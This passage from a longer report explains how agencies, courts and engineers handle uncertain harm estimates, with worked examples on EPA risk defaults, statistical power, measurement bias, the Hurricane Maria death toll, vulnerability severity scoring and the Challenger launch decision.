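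In the 1980s, EPA weighed a high estimate of one risk against a low estimate of another. It wanted to reduce the lead in petrol, but critics warned that this could increase the amount of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk by drawing a straight line from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million down to exposures of a few parts per billion. For lead, it had counted only effects that researchers had documented near current levels of exposure. Its estimate of deaths from heart disease and stroke covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data, and counted deaths among everyone else as zero.

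EPA still made the right decision, because even these figures showed that lead was far more dangerous. Reducing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men, while benzene from service stations caused fewer than four cancers a year. If the two dangers had been closer in size, a high estimate for benzene and a low one for lead could have led the agency to leave the lead in petrol.

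Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report several estimates with the probability of each, and regulators to use the average weighted by those probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes ten, the weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 per 100,000. This is about a fifth of the high estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. They argued that if society fears cancer more than other causes of death, regulators should spend more to prevent it rather than inflate the estimated number of cases.

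Their argument does not support scoring harms at their lower bound. EPA's cancer specialists acknowledged that the plausible lower bound for most of these chemicals was zero, so an agency that recorded lower bounds would have had little reason to regulate any of them.

### How much of the margin reflects real differences

Defenders of uncertainty factors reply that many of these factors allow for real differences. Suppose a dose of 0.5 milligrams is safe for a typical person, but one person in 20 is ten times as sensitive. A limit of 0.5 milligrams would leave 5,000 people unprotected in a town of 100,000. Dividing the limit by ten protects them, and would still be necessary if toxicologists knew everyone's sensitivity exactly.

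This justifies a strict limit, but not multiplying the expected number of victims by ten. As Nichols and Zeckhauser noted, some people are also less sensitive than average, and an estimate of total cases has to include them. EPA largely respects this distinction by using the lower confidence limit for safe doses and central estimates for comparisons. With the cancer defaults, however, regulators often use the same protective estimate both to set a limit and to decide which chemical deserves attention.

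The evidence on how much EPA overestimates risk is mixed. The National Research Council found that risk estimates from animal studies generally agreed with those from human studies, and that in several cases the animal estimates were not conservative for the population as a whole. But scientists can make this comparison only for chemicals with good human data, and those chemicals may not be typical. According to an EPA figure the council cited, adding up conservative estimates for a mixture of chemicals overstates the total risk by a factor of two to five, which is substantial but far less than 32.

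EPA has also removed some of the caution that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized. In the 1980s it converted doses from animals to people by surface area, which made a chemical tested on mice look about 13 times as dangerous as conversion by weight did. The ¾-power rule reduces that factor to about seven for a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person. Even so, EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments* acknowledged that commenters on the 2005 guidelines worried about the combined effect of using many defaults.

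Cases where data replaced a default factor also indicate how large the margins are. For boron, measurements of how quickly pregnant rats and pregnant women clear it from their bodies reduced the combined uncertainty factor from 100 to 66. This raised the safe dose by about half, so the default had been only somewhat too strict.

A 1996 law on pesticides requires an extra tenfold safety factor to protect infants and children unless EPA has reliable evidence that a different factor is safe. In 48 of 59 cases reviewed, the agency had found the full factor unnecessary. The default was therefore usually stricter than necessary, but it applied in the other 11 cases without anyone first having to prove that those pesticides were especially dangerous to children.

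## How epidemiology and courts decide that a harm is real

US pesticide law gives children extra protection until EPA has evidence that they don't need it. Epidemiologists, who study disease in groups of people, instead start by assuming that a chemical does not cause a disease (the null hypothesis), and they abandon this assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. US courts often rely on their studies to decide whether a company must compensate someone who has fallen ill, so a harm that researchers fail to detect may also go uncompensated.

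### What the 5% level controls

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for US judges, explains statistical significance with a coin. A fair coin tossed six times lands heads every time less than 2% of the time, so six heads are a reason to suspect the coin but not proof that it is biased. Similarly, researchers studying a chemical calculate a P value, the probability of finding an association at least as large as the one they observed if the chemical had no effect. By convention, they usually call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 5%.

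This rule limits how often chance alone makes a harmless chemical look harmful. It does not mean that 95% of significant results are correct. Suppose researchers test 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are harmful, and their studies detect half of the harmful ones. They will flag 50 harmful chemicals and about 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so nearly half of their findings will be false positives.

Lawyers and judges sometimes confuse the 5% significance level with the burden of proof. Claimants in a US civil case usually have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, but some judges have thought that a 5% level requires 95% certainty. Green and colleagues explain that this is a mistake, because a P value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect and so cannot give the probability that there is one. Researchers also choose which level to use. EPA used 10% when it assessed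 second-hand smoke, and geneticists who test very many associations at once may use 0.001% or less.

In practice, testing whether a harm is statistically significant means checking its lower bound. Researchers often express an effect as a relative risk, which is the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people, so 1 means no difference. If the 95% interval for the relative risk includes 1, the result is not significant at the 5% level. Some US courts have refused to let experts rely on a study unless the lower end of its interval was above 1, however large the best estimate was.

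### Why a small study usually misses a modest harm

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant association if the true effect has a given size. Suppose that 2% of workers who handle a solvent develop liver disease, compared with 1% of other workers, so the true relative risk is 2.0. On average, a study of 500 workers in each group would find ten cases among the exposed workers and five among the others. But that result would not be significant, because its P value is about 0.2 and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.8.

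| Workers in each group | Expected cases, exposed and unexposed | Power to detect the doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 and 5 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 20 and 10 | 45% |
| 2,300 | 46 and 23 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 100 and 50 | 98% |

The smallest study would miss a real doubling of risk about three times in four, a weakness it shares with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A stricter significance level would make it miss the harm even more often. Green and colleagues therefore advise judges to ask whether a negative study tends to exonerate a chemical or is merely inconclusive. Finding no significant difference with 5,000 workers in each group is good evidence against a doubled risk, but the same result with 500 in each group is hardly any evidence.

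Courts have disagreed about whether evidence of harm must be statistically significant. In 1989 a federal appeals court overturned a jury's verdict for a family who blamed a birth defect on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, because no published study had found a statistically significant increase in birth defects. In 2011 another appeals court ruled that a judge was wrong to require significance in a case about a rare disease, for which significant results are hard to obtain. The same year, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a drug company's argument that reports of side effects could matter to investors only if they were statistically significant.

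Positive studies that are each statistically insignificant can be significant when pooled. If five studies of the solvent each found ten cases among 500 exposed workers and five among 500 others, none would be significant alone, but together they would have 50 cases against 25, with a P value of about 0.004. In a 1993 asbestos case, a federal court in New York reasoned that no number of such studies could add up to a significant pattern, just as "adding a series of zeros together" gives zero. An appeals court later reversed the decision. Pooling is only as good as the studies, and Green and colleagues warn that a single combined figure can give false confidence when the results differ by more than chance would explain.

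### How bad measurements can hide a harm

As with the missed cases in the Claude study, a larger sample does not correct measurement errors. Suppose researchers identify liver disease with a test that detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of people without the disease. The formula used earlier for rare harms in chatbot conversations gives the measured rates:

- Exposed workers: 0.6 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.18%.
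- Unexposed workers: 0.6 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.59%.

The measured relative risk is 2.18 ÷ 1.59, or about 1.37, although the true one is 2.0. To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the researchers would now need about 8,300 workers in each group instead of 2,300.

The false alarms cause the fall in relative risk. If the test only missed cases, the measured rates would be 1.2% and 0.6%, and the ratio would still be 2.0. But false alarms add almost the same amount to both rates, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The test therefore overstates how common the disease is among exposed workers but understates how much of it the solvent causes. Among 10,000 exposed workers, 218 test positive although only 200 have the disease, while the excess over the unexposed group falls from 100 to 59.

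Epidemiologists call this bias towards the null, and it is common but not universal. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* says that errors in measuring exposure usually have this effect when they are equally likely for people with and without the disease. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* extends the rule to errors in measuring yes-or-no outcomes, such as having liver disease, if the errors are equally common in both groups and independent of other errors.

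The rule can fail when there are more than two levels of exposure. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review of studies of workers, notes that mixing up non-adjacent levels can exaggerate a risk. It adds that the rule describes an average tendency, so chance can still make a single study's result too high.

Comparing whole communities can even reverse the bias, as *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains. Suppose nobody in one town is exposed to the solvent and 1% have liver disease, while in another town half the people are exposed and 1.5% have it. Exposing half the town adds 0.5 percentage points, so exposing everyone would add 1 point. If a survey finds only 60% of the exposed people, it puts exposure in the second town at 30%. The 0.5 points are then attributed to fewer people, which raises the estimated effect of exposing everyone to about 1.7 points.

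When the bias does move an estimate towards no effect, researchers can wrongly reassure the public about a harm that affects many people. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* points out that even a small relative risk can cause many cases if enough people are exposed. For example, if a disease affects 1% of people and an exposure raises the risk by a tenth, 10 million exposed people would have 10,000 extra cases.

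### Errors that make a harm look larger

Other errors can make an effect appear where there is none. The most familiar is confounding, in which something else that differs between the groups causes the disease. Suppose the solvent is harmless, but half of the workers who handle it drink heavily, compared with 10% of the others. If 4% of heavy drinkers and 1% of everyone else develop liver disease, the rates will be 2.5% and 1.3%. The solvent will appear to almost double the risk unless the researchers adjust for drinking.

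People's memories can also mislead. Mothers of babies with birth defects may remember a mild fever during pregnancy that other mothers have forgotten, which makes fevers look dangerous. Green and colleagues point out that the court in the 1989 Bendectin case wrongly assumed a confidence interval could correct for such errors. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, on pesticides and health, adds that interviewers may ask more probing questions if they know who was exposed.

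Published studies exaggerate effects when journals or researchers favour significant results. Suppose that in the study with 500 workers in each group, five unexposed workers fall ill, as expected. On a common approximate test, the result would be significant only if at least 14 exposed workers fell ill, a relative risk of at least 2.8. If only significant studies of this size were published, readers would conclude that the solvent nearly triples the risk when it actually doubles it. Small studies can therefore miss most modest harms and overstate the ones they report.

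### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and the government's first official count was 64 deaths. Later estimates were many times higher, largely because they used different methods to decide which deaths to count.

The official count depended on doctors and officials linking each death to the storm. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Puerto Rico had not adopted a protocol from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for certifying deaths caused directly or indirectly by disasters. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* adds that doctors often did not know how to fill in death certificates after a disaster, and that paper records made deaths hard to trace. A drowning was easy to link to the hurricane, but if a man with kidney failure died because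 a power cut had stopped his dialysis, his certificate might mention only the kidney failure.

In early 2018, a Harvard-led team tried to avoid this problem by surveying 3,299 randomly chosen households. They asked who had died, calculated a death rate for the period from the hurricane to the end of December, and compared it with the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaled up to the whole island, the difference was 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% interval from 793 to 8,498.

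The interval was so wide because the households contained only about 9,500 people and reported 38 deaths after the storm. That was roughly 15 more than expected at the 2016 rate, so each extra death in the sample represented about 300 across the island. If the sample had by chance included five fewer deaths, the estimate would have fallen by about 1,500.

The government had meanwhile commissioned a study from George Washington University. Its researchers used the island's death registrations from earlier years to estimate how many people would have died without the hurricane, allowing for the many residents who had left. From September 2017 to February 2018, registered deaths exceeded this estimate by 2,975, with a 95% interval from 2,658 to 3,290. In August 2018 the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll, more than 46 times its original count.

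The better estimate was 2,975, although someone who wanted to avoid understating the disaster might have preferred 4,645. The registrations covered nearly every death on the island, while the survey sample included only a few dozen, and 2,975 lies well inside the survey's interval. The registration study also covered two more months, so a longer period cannot explain the survey's higher number. A later review, described in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors*, concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 excess deaths may have occurred by early spring 2018, which suggests that the adopted figure was slightly low, but far less so than the first figure.

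Even the low end of the survey's interval, 793 deaths, was about 12 times the official count. The survey was therefore strong evidence that the government had missed most of the deaths, though it could not measure precisely how many.

Neither study could identify the people the hurricane had killed. A registration study can show that more people died than expected, but not which of them would otherwise have lived. A list of names and an estimate of the total therefore provide different information, and a government can publish both. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* (Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues, 2021) used confirmed and probable deaths as the lower bound and excess deaths as the upper bound.

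### Bradford Hill on cause and action

Finding an association that chance cannot explain still leaves the question of what caused it. Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, discussed this problem in a lecture in 1965. He suggested nine viewpoints from which to consider an association:

- Strength: how large is it?
- Consistency: have different people found it in different places and with different methods?
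- Specificity: is it limited to particular people and a particular disease?
- Temporality: did the exposure come before the disease?
- Biological gradient: does more exposure bring more disease?
- Plausibility: is there a known biological mechanism that could explain it?
- Coherence: does it fit what else is known about the disease?
- Experiment: does removing the exposure reduce the disease?
- Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm?

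Students often learn Hill's considerations as a checklist of criteria, but *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, by Phillips and Goodman (2004), notes that he did not claim to be creating one. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes him as saying that they were not "hard and fast rules of evidence". If regulators require every item, they will reject real harms. Smoking, for example, would do badly on specificity because it causes many diseases. A new hazard may also lack a known mechanism because nobody has studied it for long.

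Hill meant the nine viewpoints to help people recognise a cause. According to *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, he said that none of them could be required as a *sine qua non*. Only temporality comes close to a strict requirement, since a cause has to precede its effect.

Hill also thought people should judge evidence without regard to what depended on the answer, but that the amount of evidence needed for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because restricting it by mistake would do little harm. Fair evidence might be enough to replace a suspect oil in a factory. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes and fatty food.

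He did not think uncertainty always justified waiting. In his closing remarks, which Rosner (2015) quotes, he said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this gives no one "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have" or to postpone the action it seems to demand.

Other scientists may let the consequences influence the finding itself. According to legal teaching material from the National Academies, the consequences of different errors can affect judgements about causation. For example, a scientist may call a substance toxic as a precaution when the evidence is uncertain. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should do this, but Hill's approach at least lets readers see the strength of the evidence separately from the reasons for acting on it.

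### When a doubled risk wins a case

A court has to decide whether a chemical harmed a particular person, which epidemiology cannot establish directly. Epidemiological studies can show that a solvent causes liver disease in general, but a sick worker who handled the solvent might have developed the disease anyway.

Some US courts have bridged this gap with a rule about relative risk. If exposed people have more than twice the usual risk, more than half of their cases would not have occurred without the exposure. A typical claimant's illness is then more likely than not due to the chemical, which meets the civil standard of proof. If *RR* is the relative risk, the share of exposed cases caused by the exposure is

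(*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*.

The results for 10,000 exposed people, when 100 would have fallen ill anyway, are:

| Relative risk | Total cases | Cases caused by the exposure | Share of cases caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 124 | 24 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 1.9 | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| 2.1 | 210 | 110 | 52% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

A lawyer's collection of cases, *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, includes one about breast implants in which a relative risk of 1.24 was so close to 1 that it was "not worth serious consideration for proving causation".

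The rule treats similar risks very differently. At a relative risk of 1.9, all 190 people who fell ill could lose their cases, even though the chemical caused 90 of the illnesses. At 2.1, all 210 could win, even though 100 would have fallen ill anyway. Some commentators and judges would prefer to pay each person in proportion to the probability that the chemical caused their illness, but Green and colleagues knew of no court that had adopted this approach in cases about toxic substances.

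Green and colleagues also list assumptions behind the rule, several of which can fail in ways that hurt claimants. For example, a chemical may make people ill earlier without adding cases over a lifetime. If it brought every case forward by five years, a study that followed everyone until death would find a relative risk of 1, even though the chemical had harmed every patient.

An average can also hide differences between people. A relative risk of about 1.5 could mean that 10% of people have five times the usual risk and the rest have 1.1 times. If someone in the sensitive group becomes ill, there is an 80% chance that the exposure caused the illness, but a calculation from the average gives only 33%.

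Evidence about the individual can also change the relative risk a claimant needs. Suppose genetics causes 50 of every 100 cases that occur without exposure, and a test rules out a genetic cause for one claimant. A relative risk above 1.5 is then enough, because the cases added by exposure outnumber the 50 remaining background cases. For reasons like these, a few courts have let claims proceed with a relative risk below 2. One court declined to treat a relative risk of 2 as a "password" and preferred to weigh the figure with the other evidence.

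Measurement error can also defeat a strong claim. If the true relative risk is 3, a study using the flawed liver disease test described earlier would estimate it at 1.74. The estimated probability that the solvent caused a worker's illness would fall from 67% to 43%, and the worker could lose the case because of the test.

A better argument for being wary of relative risks below 2 is that confounding or bias can easily produce them. In the earlier example, heavy drinking alone gave a harmless solvent a relative risk of 1.9. But this is a reason to examine a study closely rather than to set a cutoff at 2, because a confounded result is still unreliable at 2.1.

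Some courts accept only epidemiological studies as proof, which makes the evidence even harder to obtain. *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation* (2001) reports that many commentators find this inconsistent with basic principles of injury law, particularly for substances that epidemiologists have not studied. A claimant may then lose because nobody did the research, much as an untested chemical can be left out of the total risk estimate for a waste site.

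### How often precaution was a false alarm

Critics of acting before proof argue that it leads governments to regulate many harmless things. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) examined 88 cases that someone had called overreactions. Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a small number of publications.

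A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was absent. Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national reviews, and turned to journal articles if neither existed.

Only four of the 88 cases qualified. About a third were real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still too uncertain to rule out harm. The rest fell into three groups:

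- In some cases, no government had acted. Health agencies kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine despite claims that it caused autism.
- Others looked harmless only because critics had considered one part of the risk, such as the danger of living near a nuclear plant but not the problem of its waste.
- In others, reducing one danger could have increased another. Nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing chemicals but also prevent botulism, so US regulators lowered the permitted amount instead of banning them.

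The four accepted cases were a US plan to grow extra corn in case a crop disease returned, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976.

The swine flu case had the most serious consequences. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza, and one died. The government set aside $135 million to produce vaccine for the whole population and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The programme led to some deaths. Officials had reason to hurry. In 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use, and about 70,000 people had died.

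Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false positives is misplaced because they are rare compared with false negatives. The 88 cases support a weaker conclusion, that many well-known complaints of overreaction do not hold up. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Cox criticised the original version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling highly uncertain risks "real". He objected, for example, that it treated regulatory assumptions that were deliberately high as true values, and statistical associations that were in dispute as known causes.

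The count of four false alarms is also a lower bound, because cases with uncertain evidence could not be counted, and some of those risks may turn out not to exist. If every uncertain case proved to be a false alarm, the total would be more than 30. Hansen and Tickner rightly object when critics treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety, but a lack of proof that an alarm was false does not show that it was justified either.

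The review also cannot show that false positives are rarer than false negatives. Its 88 cases came from lists compiled largely by critics of regulation, whereas the report that includes it, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), consists mostly of cases its editors chose because governments had ignored early warnings. Comparing the two kinds of error would require a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out and followed long enough to learn which harms were real.

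## How safety engineering rates hazards before harm occurs

Engineers who build aircraft, weapons and chemical plants have to judge dangers early, ideally before anyone gets hurt, whereas epidemiologists cannot measure a harm until people have fallen ill. The engineers give each hazard two ratings, one for the worst result it could credibly cause and one for how likely that result is. A clean record may justify a lower probability, but it doesn't change the worst result the hazard could cause.

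### One hazard, two ratings

The US Department of Defense sets out this method in *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard for its weapons, vehicles and other systems. As AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management* explains, engineers choose a severity category by identifying the hazard's potential for death or injury, environmental damage or financial loss. Leaving the environment aside, the four categories are:

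- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

Engineers then choose a probability level and look up the risk in a matrix. The numbers in the first column are examples from an appendix to the standard, which also describes the levels in words.

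| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, probable (at least 1 in 100) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, occasional (at least 1 in 1,000) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, remote (at least 1 in a million) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

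Suppose an army depot runs 20 self-driving forklifts, and the sensor that should stop them sometimes misses a crouching person. This has happened three times in the past year, and each time the worker jumped clear, so the fault has injured nobody.

A loaded forklift can crush a person, so the engineer rates the severity as catastrophic. The word "credible" means the engineer doesn't have to consider a forklift hitting a fuel tank and destroying the depot if there is no fuel tank nearby, though people can disagree about which accidents are credible.

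The engineer has to rate the probability of a death, not of a sensor failure. If the forklifts last ten years and the failures continue at three a year, the fleet will have 30 failures, or 1.5 per forklift. If she judges that one failure in 50 would kill someone, the probability of a death is about 1.5 ÷ 50, or 0.03 per forklift. That is level B, which makes the risk high in the matrix. She should also rate the lesser injuries. If one failure in five would keep someone off work, the severity is marginal and the probability is frequent. That makes the risk serious, which is below high, so the possible death determines the priority.

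The one-in-50 figure is a guess, and three failures without a death hardly test it. Even if half of all such failures were fatal, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three in a row killed no one.

Suppose the depot fits bumpers that stop a forklift on contact and make a death 100 times less likely. The probability falls to 0.0003, which is level D, and the risk drops to serious. The severity stays catastrophic because a forklift whose bumper fails can still kill. Even at a probability of one in ten million, the risk would be medium. To get below medium, the depot would have to use vehicles too light and slow to cause more than bruises, or keep people out of their way altogether.

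The 2012 version raised the dollar thresholds for the categories, so a $5 million loss that was catastrophic under the previous version is now only critical.

The probability of failure is harder to estimate for new software, because it has no history of failures. Under the standard, engineers must therefore combine severity with how much control the software has. Software that controls a potentially fatal hazard with no chance for a person to step in needs the most demanding analysis and testing, however rarely its developers expect it to fail.

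### Near misses on two scales

A realized-harm score measures the harm an event caused, while a potential-harm score measures the harm it could credibly have caused. The three forklift failures hurt nobody, so they would score "negligible" on a realized-harm scale like the AI Incident Tracker's, but an engineer would put them in the highest severity category. If another forklift then knocked over a rack in an empty building and broke $150,000 of equipment, the realized-harm scale would rank that accident above the three near misses.

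An insurer paying claims needs a score for what happened, while a depot manager deciding what to repair first needs one for what could happen next. Potential scores can't be added up to measure harm, since 30 near misses, each with a one-in-50 chance of death, amount to an expected 0.6 deaths, not 30. If a scale mixes the two kinds of score, as the older one in the AI Incident Database does, its count of "severe" incidents doesn't show how many people died.

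Drug regulators define potential harm more narrowly. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) classifies a reaction as life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if a more severe reaction might have caused death. A patient who stops breathing and recovers meets this definition, but one with a mild rash does not, even if the same rash sometimes becomes fatal. By analogy, a worker who jumps out of a forklift's path has been in real danger, unlike one who watches a forklift stop correctly.

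Potential scores also have a weakness, because almost any heavy machine can kill. If most of a depot's hazards are rated catastrophic, severity doesn't help the manager choose among them, and the ranking depends on probabilities that engineers may have estimated from very little evidence.

### When silence scores ten out of ten

Computer security specialists also rate severity by what could happen. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a base score from 0 to 10 that assumes the reasonable worst-case impact, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public catalogue of software flaws, publishes these scores, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS does not measure risk. Similarly, a severity category alone does not measure the risk from a forklift.

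When a company announces a flaw but withholds some of the details, NVD analysts fill the gaps with worst-case values. They give a flaw published with no details at all the maximum score of 10.0, which is rated "critical". The AI Incident Tracker, by contrast, rates a child's distress "negligible" when the reporter doesn't mention it.

When details are missing, the rule penalizes the party most likely to have them. A company that thinks 10.0 is unfair can publish the details and ask for a lower score. In the YouTube Kids case, nobody had a comparable reason to find out how the children were affected.

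False alarms waste the time of the people who repair software. Suppose a hospital's technicians can fix ten flaws a week, and their list contains ten undocumented flaws scored 10.0 and ten documented ones scored 9.5. If they work down the list, they spend the first week on the undocumented flaws, some of which may be trivial, while attackers can read full descriptions of the documented ones. The technicians would do better to check which flaws attackers are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of those, and federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix a flaw once it is listed.

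Severity scores are also less exact than they look with a decimal point. For the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), two of three specialists scored each flaw in a random sample. The two raters chose identical sets of values for only 8 of 69 flaws (12%). This figure overstates their disagreement because a match required agreement on all eight base values in the version of CVSS they used, and different sets of values can produce similar scores. Two people who agree on each value 77% of the time will agree on all eight only about 12% of the time (0.77⁸).

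NVD now applies its worst-case rule to fewer flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, let a contract for the analysis lapse in February 2024, and by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 flaws were waiting to be analyzed. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely score flaws that their submitters had already scored. It would also prioritize flaws that met certain criteria and label the rest "lowest priority".

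The "lowest priority" label shows a flaw's place in the queue, not its severity, and NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. But a busy technician could easily read the label as "harmless". A database can therefore rate flaws as more severe when details are missing, while making flaws that haven't been analysed look less serious.

Leaving the scoring to submitters also risks bias, because many of them made the faulty software. heise security's *CVSS* (2026) calls it an open secret that software publishers play down their own errors. NIST officials told the auditors that bias was possible but gave no evidence of it. The auditors noted that a vendor may know things about a flaw that the public does not, and estimated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by scoring less.

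### Counting a blank as "related"

Drug safety rules, too, often assume a higher risk when information is missing. For drugs already on sale, under the European Medicines Agency guideline, a medical problem counts as a suspected reaction if a patient or doctor spontaneously reports it after taking or prescribing the drug, even when nobody has stated a link.

In trials, doctors usually record whether they think each problem is related to the treatment. Many trial statisticians count a problem as related if the doctor left the answer blank, though this is a convention, not a general legal requirement. *Imputing Partial Dates*, advice from the industry group PHUSE, applies the same thinking to missing dates and tells analysts to "assume the worst". Suppose a patient took her first dose on 10 March, but her file says only that her headaches began in March. The analyst enters 10 March, so the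 headaches count as starting on treatment. The analyst also flags the date as assumed, so a reader can remove it and see whether the result changes.

Counting blanks as related raises the number of suspected reactions, but it can make the drug look safer relative to the placebo. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, and doctors link 20 problems to the drug and ten to the placebo, leaving another ten blank in each group. Adding the blanks gives 30 and 20, so the difference is still ten, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. This is the same bias towards the null as in the liver disease example.

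Reporting doubtful cases causes more trouble when people must read each report. In the United States, a company testing a new drug must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an urgent report if it suspects that the drug caused a serious and unexpected problem. Companies also reported problems that the drug had probably not caused. The FDA wrote in *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010) that these extra reports may have complicated or delayed its detection of real dangers. It told companies to look for evidence that the drug caused a problem before reporting it.

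FDA still received many uninformative safety reports under the new rule. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes a study in which agency staff found that 86% of 160 urgent reports from 2015 were uninformative or did not meet the criteria for submission. FDA's cancer and blood disease office alone had received an average of 17,686 reports a year from 2006 to 2014. If 86% of those were also of little use, reviewers had to find about 2,500 useful reports among more than 15,000 others each year.

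Hospitals running the trials also receive such reports. Perez, Finnigan and colleagues (2016) interviewed staff at cancer trial sites for *Clinical Trial Electronic Portals for Expedited Safety Reporting*, and those at active sites called the volume "staggering". The study interviewed few people, but their complaint fits FDA's numbers.

Companies have little reason to send fewer reports. The FDA researchers named legal liability as one barrier to improvement. A company that leaves out a report may have to defend that choice in court, while an unnecessary report mostly wastes other people's time. FDA issued new guidance in December 2025, partly to reduce over-reporting, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025).

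Comparing groups, which the 2010 rule also encouraged, is a better remedy than guessing about each patient, because it can reduce false alarms without hiding a real danger. One heart attack in a 70-year-old is almost no evidence about a drug, but 12 heart attacks among people taking it and four among the same number taking a placebo would justify an urgent report.

### Who had to prove what before Challenger

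The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. NASA had recognized how severe such a failure could be. Since December 1982 it had listed the joint as "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and the argument on the night before the launch was about how likely the joint was to fail.

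Forecasters predicted unusual cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rubber O-rings would seal too slowly. In a conference call with NASA, the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

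Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the Rogers Commission's inquiry into the accident that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said this reversed the usual practice, in which engineers had to show that the shuttle was ready. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who changed his recommendation, similarly said that he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the booster would not work, but couldn't.

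Incomplete evidence favours whichever side does not have to prove its case. The engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights and had reasons to connect it with cold, but Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. The shuttle was allowed to fly because the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, and the same evidence would have kept it on the ground if Thiokol had needed to prove the launch safe.

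The engineers who opposed launching Challenger could have made a stronger case from existing records. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) criticised a comparison that included only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. Among all flights, including the undamaged ones, damage had occurred on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven damaged. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because investigators chose the comparison after the accident, but the evidence was still not weak.

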